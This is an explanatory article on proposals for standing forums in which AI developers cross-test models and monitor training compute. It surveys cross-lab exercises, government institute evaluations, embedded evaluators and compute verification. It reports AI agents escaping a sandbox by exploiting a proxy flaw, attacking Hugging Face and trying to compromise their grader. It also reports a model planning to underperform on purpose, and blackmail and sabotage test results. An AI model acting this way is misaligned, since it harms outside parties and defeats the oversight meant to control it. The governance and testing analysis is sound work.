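# Standing forums for shared safety testing and compute monitoring among AI developers

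## What a standing forum is, and why AI developers are discussing one

A standing forum is a body of three or more parties that continues to exist between the agreements its members make. Arms control, nuclear power and finance have long had such bodies. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and several governments began to discuss whether AI needs one too. Members of such a forum could test one another's models for dangerous abilities and check that nobody exceeds an agreed limit on the computing power used to develop new models.

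A standing forum is a body that outlasts any one agreement, has rules about who may join and how members leave, meets regularly, and has staff or procedures of its own. Suppose three companies agree to test one another's next model. They have to settle which tests to run, how much access the testers get, who sees the results, and what happens to the data. If the agreement covers only that occasion, they have to settle all of this again for the next one, possibly during a dispute. With a forum, they can settle these matters once and use the same terms in later agreements.

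Membership rules stop a company that dislikes a finding from claiming that the others had no right to make it. Regular meetings, such as one every two months, spare members from having to request one, which can seem like an accusation. The forum's own staff or procedures prevent any single member from controlling the records. Most standing forums have a permanent staff, but a group with a rotating chair and a written procedure for handling test results would also qualify.

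Treaties and regulators resemble standing forums but differ from them. A treaty binds the states that agree to it, and companies cannot sign one. Some treaties set up a forum to administer them, but a forum can also exist without a treaty. A regulator gets its powers from law and applies them to firms whether or not the firms agree. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate safety obligations for the most advanced AI companies and propose a new regulator to enforce them, with "significant penalties" for those that fail to comply. The companies would answer to that regulator without being members of it.

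A standards document tells developers how to do something, and it can exist without anyone having to meet. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, is working towards such documents. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and that it does not seek to mandate requirements.

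The arrangement most similar to a standing forum is a single joint exercise, in which rivals also test each other. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, but no body remained afterwards to repeat the exercise. A deal like this, made for one occasion or a limited time, is an ad hoc arrangement.

### Models, compute and verification

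An AI model is in essence a very large set of numbers, its parameters. A training run is the process, from start to finish, in which computers adjust those numbers step by step until the model performs well on a mass of examples. For the largest models it occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Compute is the computing power that goes into training a model or into running it afterwards. Engineers count it in chip-hours or in total arithmetic operations. To take invented figures, 10,000 chips working for 90 days give 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the run achieves 40 per cent of that, then the total over 7,776,000 seconds is

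10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

Proposals to limit AI development often express the limits in compute because chips are physical objects, and buying and running them produces invoices and electricity bills, whereas a model's abilities show up only in tests.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. A forum for these developers cannot write its membership rules until it decides where the frontier begins, which is hard to define. The Australian government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability" but has yet to give a threshold. Anthropic has proposed thresholds that it would review at least once a year and eventually restate in terms of capability instead of compute. Its reason, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay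 reads like a Cold War playbook*, is that dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To measure capability, testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer system and count how often it succeeds. To study behaviour, they might give it a chance to cheat and record whether it does. They usually run risky tests inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world.

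Verification means others checking that a party has done what it agreed to do. It concerns a company's conduct rather than a model's properties, though the two can overlap. Cross-testing, in which one developer evaluates another's model, may also show whether the second developer kept a promise about safeguards. But it is of little use for verifying a limit on compute, because tests on a finished model give at best a rough idea of how much compute went into it.

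### Why caution is hard to start alone

Companies may all race even when each fears going too fast. Suppose two developers can each slow down or race, with made-up scores for the outcomes: each gets 4 if both slow and 2 if both race, and if only one slows, it gets 1 while the other gets 3. If a developer thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better only when p is above one half. A forum that let the two check on each other might raise p above one half without any penalties. But if racing while the other slows scored 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of p, and checking would help only if breaking an agreement to slow down carried a serious penalty. Developers who say they would slow down if the others did are in effect claiming that the first set of scores describes their situation.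 Outsiders can't easily tell whether they are right, and the powers a forum would need depend heavily on the answer.

### The breach, the letter and the essay

Company heads were asking for a shared body before that summer's alarms. At the Group of Seven summit in France in June 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called for an "international forum" to set testing standards, analyse risks impartially and give nations a place to cooperate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release, on a voluntary basis at first. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

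The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, did the most to make the matter urgent. It took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation that used ExploitGym, a set of tasks for measuring how well models exploit software flaws. The breach involved about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks in many steps. According to Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed the legal side of the breach, roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and the rest on the released model GPT-5.6 Sol.

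According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents escaped their sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a proxy server and gaining higher access rights until they reached a machine with an internet connection. OpenAI says they also inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks. Hundreds of them then attacked its infrastructure. Holland & Knight adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

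The breach caused minimal economic damage, but the company it affected was not part of the test. Other firms therefore have reason to care how a developer runs its evaluations, as well as what it finds. The breach also complicates the case for more testing, because the test itself created the danger. A forum that ran evaluations of this type would have to contain them better than OpenAI did.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later it had 1,224, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprinted the text and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki,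 the chief scientist of OpenAI. They worried most that automating AI research could push capabilities ahead of anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as being able to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary".

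The signatories also did not agree on what the tools should be. The Decoder quotes comments that some of them left beside their names. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, but hoped they would not sprawl. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, preferred that developers design them voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of coordinating, but weak evidence that they want a standing forum in particular.

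Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was the Hugging Face breach, which had persuaded him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

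Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) criticizes this reasoning because the breach happened on a test range with the safeguards deliberately off, and because Amodei never explains how he arrived at his forecast. The criticism of the forecast is fair, since he presents it as a worry and shows no calculation. The criticism about the safeguards is weaker, because a sandbox is meant to hold a model whose other safeguards are off, and this one failed to do so. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) lists Google, Anthropic and Meta alongside OpenAI among the companies that confirmed containment failures in September.

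Amodei set out three steps, and they differ in how much they need a forum:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps to its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compares it to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and alone. As Holland & Knight point out, it requires no coordination between competitors, and so it requires no forum.
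2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. By Holland & Knight's reading the limits could apply to training compute, to the nature of training runs, or to the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

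He did not ask for a moratorium, saying that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". When he set out the steps, he did not name a body to carry out the second or the third. He preferred legislation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary, quotes him calling regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it reaches those that will not cooperate. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that laws take time and that companies should meanwhile set standards together voluntarily. This leaves open whether a forum would operate only until legislation arrives or continue alongside it.

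In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) reported that embedded evaluators had begun work with Anthropic, proposed five principles for legislation, and again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the evaluators' arrival but judged that the developers were giving them less than the employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If thezvi is right, the easiest of the three steps has already run into a problem that would be worse in a forum, where some of those seeking access would be competitors.

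### Which arrangements already qualify

Other plans followed the first essay. Musk suggested that rival developers test one another's models before release, and Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. Those two companies and Google are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The planners have not decided whether it should run tests itself, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. On 9 November, governments and companies launched the Paris call for AI safety (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026).

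| Arrangement | Who takes part | Standing forum? | Tests, monitors or talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, 2025 | Two developers | No: one occasion | Tested |
| OpenAI–Anthropic agreement, under negotiation | Two developers | No: two parties, no body | Would test |
| Musk's proposal, September 2026 | Rival developers | Not specified | Would test |
| Frontier Model Forum | Most large frontier developers; xAI is outside | Yes | Talks |
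| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes | Yes | Tests, in joint exercises |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | One developer and outside evaluators | No: continuing, but without members | Monitor |
| US–China incident hotline, planned | Two governments | No: a channel | Would talk |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | US president and six companies | No: a voluntary text | Neither tests nor monitors |
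| Paris call, November 2026 | Governments and companies | No: a declaration | Talks; promises common evaluations |
| Hassabis's standards body, proposed July 2026 | Developers, government, independent experts | Yes, if founded | Would test |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | Yes, if founded | Would set standards; testing undecided |

The Paris call shows why the definition requires more than a list of names. It is open to new signatories, and those who signed promised a common framework for evaluation and agreed to study a specific mechanism for international cooperation. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes that the French presidency's communiqué contains neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions, and a promise to study a mechanism does not establish one. Embedded evaluators come closer to meeting the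 definition because they have staff, procedures and a continuing presence, which some forums lack. However, they connect one company to its evaluators and do not include its rivals.

Of the arrangements already operating, only one is a standing body of developers, and it mainly holds discussions. The standing body that does testing belongs to governments. Developers have tested each other's models only ad hoc. None of these arrangements yet includes a shared count of the compute that several companies use.

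## Testing each other's models through a shared body

In a shared test, the parties choose a risk and a test for it, the developer grants access to its model, the testers run the model and score what it did, the developer replies, and someone publishes the result. Two companies can do this by themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. A standing body would help most at the steps where one company otherwise has to rely on its rival's judgement or goodwill.

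### The steps of a shared test

Developers who want to know whether their next models could break out of a sandbox, as OpenAI's agents did on the way to Hugging Face, have to choose tasks that test for this and decide what result would count as a failure. Two companies working without a shared body tend to use the tests they already own. In 2025 each ran its in-house evaluations with few changes, and neither reported a pass mark. A standing body could set the tasks and the pass mark before anyone knows whose model will do badly. It would also require fewer contracts, since six developers who all want to test one another need 15 two-party agreements (6 × 5 ÷ 2), but only six if each signs with the same body.

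The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). They could use these meetings to agree on common tests, but none of the accord's four commitments commits the companies to testing each other's models.

The developer grants access by giving the testers an account, deciding which safeguards to switch off and setting an end date. A company with a worrying model has good reason to offer as little access as it can. The body's rules could set a minimum level of access that every member must give, and its staff could log what the testers do so that the developer can check that nobody used the account for anything other than testing.

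The testers then connect the model to a scaffold, the software that hands it tasks and carries out its tool commands. A scaffold that suits one company's models may not suit another's. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic's report on the 2025 tests, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe using a text-only scaffold they had built for Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with their tools in about 6 per cent of all transcripts, and a model that makes such errors can look safer than it is. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its own report that more standardised scaffolding would make later rounds easier, and that government institutes could be particularly useful for this. A permanent staff could maintain one scaffold for all developers and let each of them check it before the test.

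The number of runs matters too, because dangerous behaviour can be rare. OpenAI ran 100 trials of each of its tests for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. If a model behaves well in all 100 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent, since a model with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of passing every time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After 1,000 clean runs, that rate falls to 0.3 per cent. Members who pool their runs on one scaffold can therefore look for rarer faults without each doing more runs.

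Tests like these produce more transcripts than people can read, so another AI model usually scores them. These automatic graders make more mistakes on some models than on others. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions, in roughly 20 variations each, and its grader placed the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors, they attributed most of the gap to the grader, which often scored tactful refusals as compliance. Without that check, OpenAI would have published a misleading ranking of its competitor. In a standing body, people who work for neither company could check a sample of the scores.

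OpenAI and Anthropic showed each other their results before publishing, to reduce the chance of a major misunderstanding. This worked because both wanted to publish. If one company had disliked the other's findings, it could have delayed publication, or offered to soften its own findings about the other's models in exchange for changes. A forum could give the developer a fixed period to reply, print its objections beside the findings, and publish on a set date whether or not the developer agrees, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

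### How much the testers can see

Which questions testers can answer depends on how much access they have to the model. Those with the least access use the application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to the model.

| Access | What testers can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model behaves for a paying customer | Whether the model or an outside filter stopped a harmful answer |
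| Reduced safeguards | What the model itself will do when asked or tempted | Whether the filters would have worked; abilities the model does not show when prompted |
| Model internals | Signs of deception in the model's computations; abilities that further training brings out | How the developer trains the model and uses it in-house |
| Embedded evaluators | What training rewards, what happens during internal use, what staff know | Whatever the developer keeps out of the agreed scope |

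Testers who can only send prompts and read answers have black-box access, whether the filters are on or off. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found such access insufficient for many rigorous audits. In one of OpenAI's own examples, staff led o3 to believe that a high score on a test would cause it to lose some of its abilities. In its reasoning, the text a model writes out before it answers, o3 planned to get several questions wrong on purpose. A tester who saw only the answers would have recorded a mediocre score.

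Even a reciprocal deal can give the two sides unequal access. OpenAI could read and quote Claude Opus 4's reasoning, while Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had to leave out every test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning. Two companies may not notice such a gap until they have begun work. A shared body could prevent it by setting a minimum level of access in writing beforehand.

Model internals include the parameters, the activity inside the model while it runs, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. A developer is very unlikely to give a competitor the parameters, because anyone who has them can run and copy the model. A shared body could offer this level of access only through staff who work for none of its members, probably on the developer's premises.

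Embedded evaluators already work in roughly this way, though for one company at a time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four organisations that will work with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, will run two assessments around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse model internals during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review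 of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning reward in a way the model's designers did not intend).

These teams can see things that no outside tester could, including source code, training data and unreleased models. Critics object to the conditions of this access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four teams seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to other staff, and that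 it expects to deepen the arrangement.

OpenAI's answer is reasonable but limited, and it is also a reason to have a forum. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator. In October, METR had proposed a standard under which evaluators would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's actual scope is narrower. A single evaluator that wants the work has little leverage to insist on more access, but a body that all the large developers belong to could make the same minimum access a condition of membership.

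Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI could serve as a starting point. thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The terms are weakest on what employees tell the team, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

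The dispute at Anthropic is about money. Its first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A forum that collected fees from its members and appointed the evaluators would remove part of the problem.

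Lack of time also limits evaluators. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

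In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI tested the same two Claude models and compared them with the same four of its own. All six models were already public. Both companies tested through the API, and each relaxed some of the filters outside its models for the other. They published separate reports on 27 August.

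For its largest test, Anthropic had a version of Claude play simulated users and lead the models into difficult situations, starting from 250 prompts. This produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude graded them, mostly without being told which model it was grading. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, such as for bomb recipes or help planning terrorist attacks, and in most cases simply asking was enough. OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best models or better on most measures, but it refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 per cent of conversations, against less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which in the worst cases meant encouraging users who seemed delusional.

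Anthropic also placed the models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Bowman and colleagues had to change the scenarios for these two models, so their results cannot be compared with those of the other models. In another test, each model had to complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at the sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's, largely because they worked better with Anthropic's software.

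The Claude models did better in some areas of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI's own models did better in others. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on a test of keeping a password secret. In tests of factual questions without web browsing, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. On one of these tests, about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as they did, but it also made more things up. OpenAI also ran 13 scheming scenarios. In one, a model has promised a supervisor not to use a powerful tool but would do much better by using it. Averaged over all 13, the two companies' models differed very little, although OpenAI had developed most of the scenarios to catch its own smaller models.

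Neither company claimed that these numbers rank the models precisely. Both chose hard situations on purpose, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the same behavior occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic added that the absolute scores from its simulated conversations have no meaning, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary choice of starting prompts. Larger differences between models are more credible, especially where the tester reported a result against its own interest, as Anthropic did with o3.

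The findings also came too late to affect a launch. All six models were in use before the tests began, and OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to its own models, in early August, before either report appeared. Rivals have shown that they can test each other's released models and publish awkward results, but they have not yet shown that they would do so for a model that one of them is about to release.

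Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated exercises of this kind to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because of the logistics and because testers know a rival's models less well than their own. They thought that publishing test materials for any developer to use could scale better. A standing body would reduce the logistical work. Open publication requires even less, but it leaves each developer free to ignore the tests or to train its models to pass them.

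### The binding deal of 2026

The two companies later tried to formalize mutual testing in a contract, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported on 21 September 2026. Under the proposed contract, each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and kept none of the other's data. 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞* reports that the contract excluded unreleased models.

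Later accounts disagree about what happened to the deal. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Mint describe the talks as ongoing, as Fladgate does. But SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* places them in early 2026 and cites a person familiar with them who did not know whether the companies had finished before the July breach. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", though he relies on another outlet's summary.

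Nearly all of this comes from one article, whose headline puts the near-agreement in the past. Both companies declined to comment, and neither appears to have announced a signed contract since. The talks most likely stalled or ended without a signature, so "under negotiation" probably overstates how active they are. Even a signed contract would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

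### Joint exercises by government institutes

Governments have done more joint testing than companies have. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, known until late 2025 as a network of AI safety institutes, has published three joint exercises. The institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents.

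Adan and colleagues used the published documents to code the role of each of the ten member institutes in each exercise, including whether it had designed the tests and whether it had run the models. This gave 29 records because the United States did not take part in the last exercise. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for annotators and led the analysis. Among the other members, Australia ran models in both of the 2025 exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office ran them in the exercise on agents.

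Kenya's role in the exercises grew, but it did not gain control of the testing. In the multilingual exercise, its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. For the agents exercise, they wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which made Kenya one of only two non-lead institutes to contribute new tasks. But the lead institute ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with its own tools. Of the four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, only Kenya did not run a model.

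Poverty does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada has no documented model runs either. Adan and colleagues note that documents cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. The pilot's report names only its leads, so other members' part in it is unknown. The division of labour may still have affected quality. In the agents exercise, the automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and Kenya, whose staff could best have spotted errors in Kiswahili, had no control over the grader. Adan and colleagues do not claim that these gaps made the scoring less reliable.

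A developer can belong to a forum and still be unable to check its test results. If a small developer writes a few tasks and engineers at OpenAI or Google run them, the small developer has to take the outcome on trust. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

They also found no published exercise after July 2025. The network may have done work it has not released, but a standing body evidently does not guarantee that tests will be published regularly.

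Government institutes have nevertheless had pre-release access to a model, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not give each other. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release in December 2024. Developers may be more willing to give early access to institutes that don't sell competing models.

### What could follow from a failed test

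None of these exercises obliged a developer to act on a bad result. In their 2023 paper *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain research and development whenever one of their models fails a set of evaluations. Other developers would learn of the discovery and pause related work too. Researchers would then analyse the capability and put safeguards in place, and work would resume only when it met agreed safety thresholds.

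If only the company whose model failed had to pause, testing honestly would make it fall behind its competitors. A joint pause removes that disadvantage, but it also holds back companies whose models passed.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Public pressure could hold developers to voluntary pauses, developers could agree collectively to pause, several developers could submit to one auditor, or the law could require the tests and the pause. The version with one auditor comes closest to a standing forum. The auditor evaluates every participant's models, and all the developers agree to pause if any model fails. The auditor has no product of its own to favour. It could also tell the other developers which capability it had found in one developer's model without revealing how training produced it. But if its test is weak, the auditor will wrongly clear every participant's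 models.

A rule that one failure stops everyone also makes false alarms expensive. Suppose six developers each submit two models a year, and the test wrongly fails a safe model 5 per cent of the time. If all 12 models are safe, the chance of at least one needless joint pause in a year is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46 per cent.

If a pause requires a second, independent test to fail as well, the chance of a false alarm on each model drops to 0.25 per cent, and the yearly figure to about 3 per cent. But requiring two failures also means missing more dangerous models. If each test catches a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, both catch it only 81 per cent of the time. A forum could reduce the harm from these misses by taking milder steps after a first failure, such as delaying the release or restoring filters, and pausing jointly only if the second test confirms the result. Alaga and Schuett thought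 the scheme promising, but named competition law as a major obstacle.

A failed test can have consequences even without such a scheme. Elon Musk argued that if a company releases a model after a rival has warned it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan, who quotes him, sees this as a problem for voluntary schemes, because the first company to join creates a written record of known dangers, while a company that stays out has none. He infers that cross-testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary. That seems too strong, since the companies did it voluntarily in 2025. But the makers of those models had already accepted the risk of releasing them, so his argument is much stronger for tests before release.

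### Secrets and shared blind spots

Ehsan also raises the objection that letting a rival probe a developer's model reveals its weaknesses to the company best able to exploit them. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. Company lawyers are likely to raise these risks before any others.

The objection is weaker for models already on sale, because competitors can buy API access like anyone else. The two companies used the same public API in 2025. The added exposure comes from the relaxed filters and the organised list of failures. A forum could limit the number of queries, log them, and give the full list of failures only to the developer and the forum's own staff.

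The proposed 2026 contract's ban on keeping data would have protected secrets but made results somewhat less accurate. OpenAI discovered its grader's mistakes because staff reread the transcripts. If testers have to delete the transcripts, nobody can later check a score that the developer disputes. A standing body could store them where neither company's researchers can use them, which two companies cannot easily arrange between themselves.

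The objection holds for unreleased models and model internals. OpenAI may withhold information to protect intellectual property even from Apollo, which sells no competing model, so it seems unlikely to give Anthropic's engineers more. Cross-testing, in which one developer's staff examine another's model, will probably be limited to little more than the public interface, and deeper testing will need neutral staff.

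The worry about blind spots, however, is a reason not to share too much. Suppose each of three teams misses a particular fault 30 per cent of the time. If their methods are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If they all use the same test, they all miss it 30 per cent of the time, and three clean reports are no better evidence than one. The rate for real teams falls somewhere between these figures, since they read the same research and often hire from one another.

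Bowman and colleagues argue for variety in testing because a test designer has so many choices that no single team can explore them all. OpenAI's experience supports this argument. It valued Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour because they went beyond the areas it usually examines. The US and UK institutes took the same approach with o1, running separate tests that complemented each other.

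Forum members can use a common framework and still run different tests. They could share the software, the access rules and a small core of tests with agreed pass marks, while each adds tests of its own that the developer does not see in advance. This would also make it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass. Every member's tests would still have some weaknesses, above all that a model may recognise it is being tested and behave accordingly. More prompts from more companies may not expose that, which is the strongest reason to include some testers who can observe the model in training and in everyday use.

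## Monitoring computing power under a shared agreement

Tests on a finished model reveal little about how much compute went into it, so parties that agree on a limit have to find each developer's chips, add up the hours the chips ran, confirm what they were used for, and agree on what to report. An agreement might limit the size of a single training run, or the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. The second kind of limit is harder to check because someone has to sort all the company's work by purpose.

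### Why compute can be counted, and what the count misses

Inspectors can count the chips that a large training run needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that compute is measurable, for example in operations per second, and that few companies have enough of it. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that data centres and their power supplies are also visible. Once the parties have identified a site, an agreement can require its owner to provide logs of what the machines did.

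Compute is only a rough guide to a model's danger. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general-purpose one, and that developers may come to rely more on efficient algorithms than on compute. It proposes regulating according to how people use a model and whether its training data suit that use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt large training runs worldwide. It accepts that compute is a proxy for risk, but favors it because it is an objective number that regulators can act on before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests can miss dangers nobody thought of.

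Frazier and Reddie's objection is strong against laws that use compute to decide which models are dangerous. It is weaker against an agreement to slow down the largest developers, because compute is one of the main inputs to their research.

Monitors who count only the compute used in training runs can miss a change in the pace of research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded with confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The data are not public, so outsiders cannot check either claim. If METR is right, rivals watching only the growth of Anthropic's training compute would have noticed nothing unusual. Recent proposals therefore also count the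 compute used for experiments and by AI agents that do research.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could establish where chips are. They can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chip leaves. Inspectors could start immediately, but only with the owner's permission.

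The alternative is to verify each chip's location remotely. Servers in known places send the chip signals and time its replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second can be at most 150 kilometres away (300,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2). This would spare companies the visits and might reveal only the chip's general area. But anyone who extracts the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies can fake its location, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs more tamper-resistant chips.

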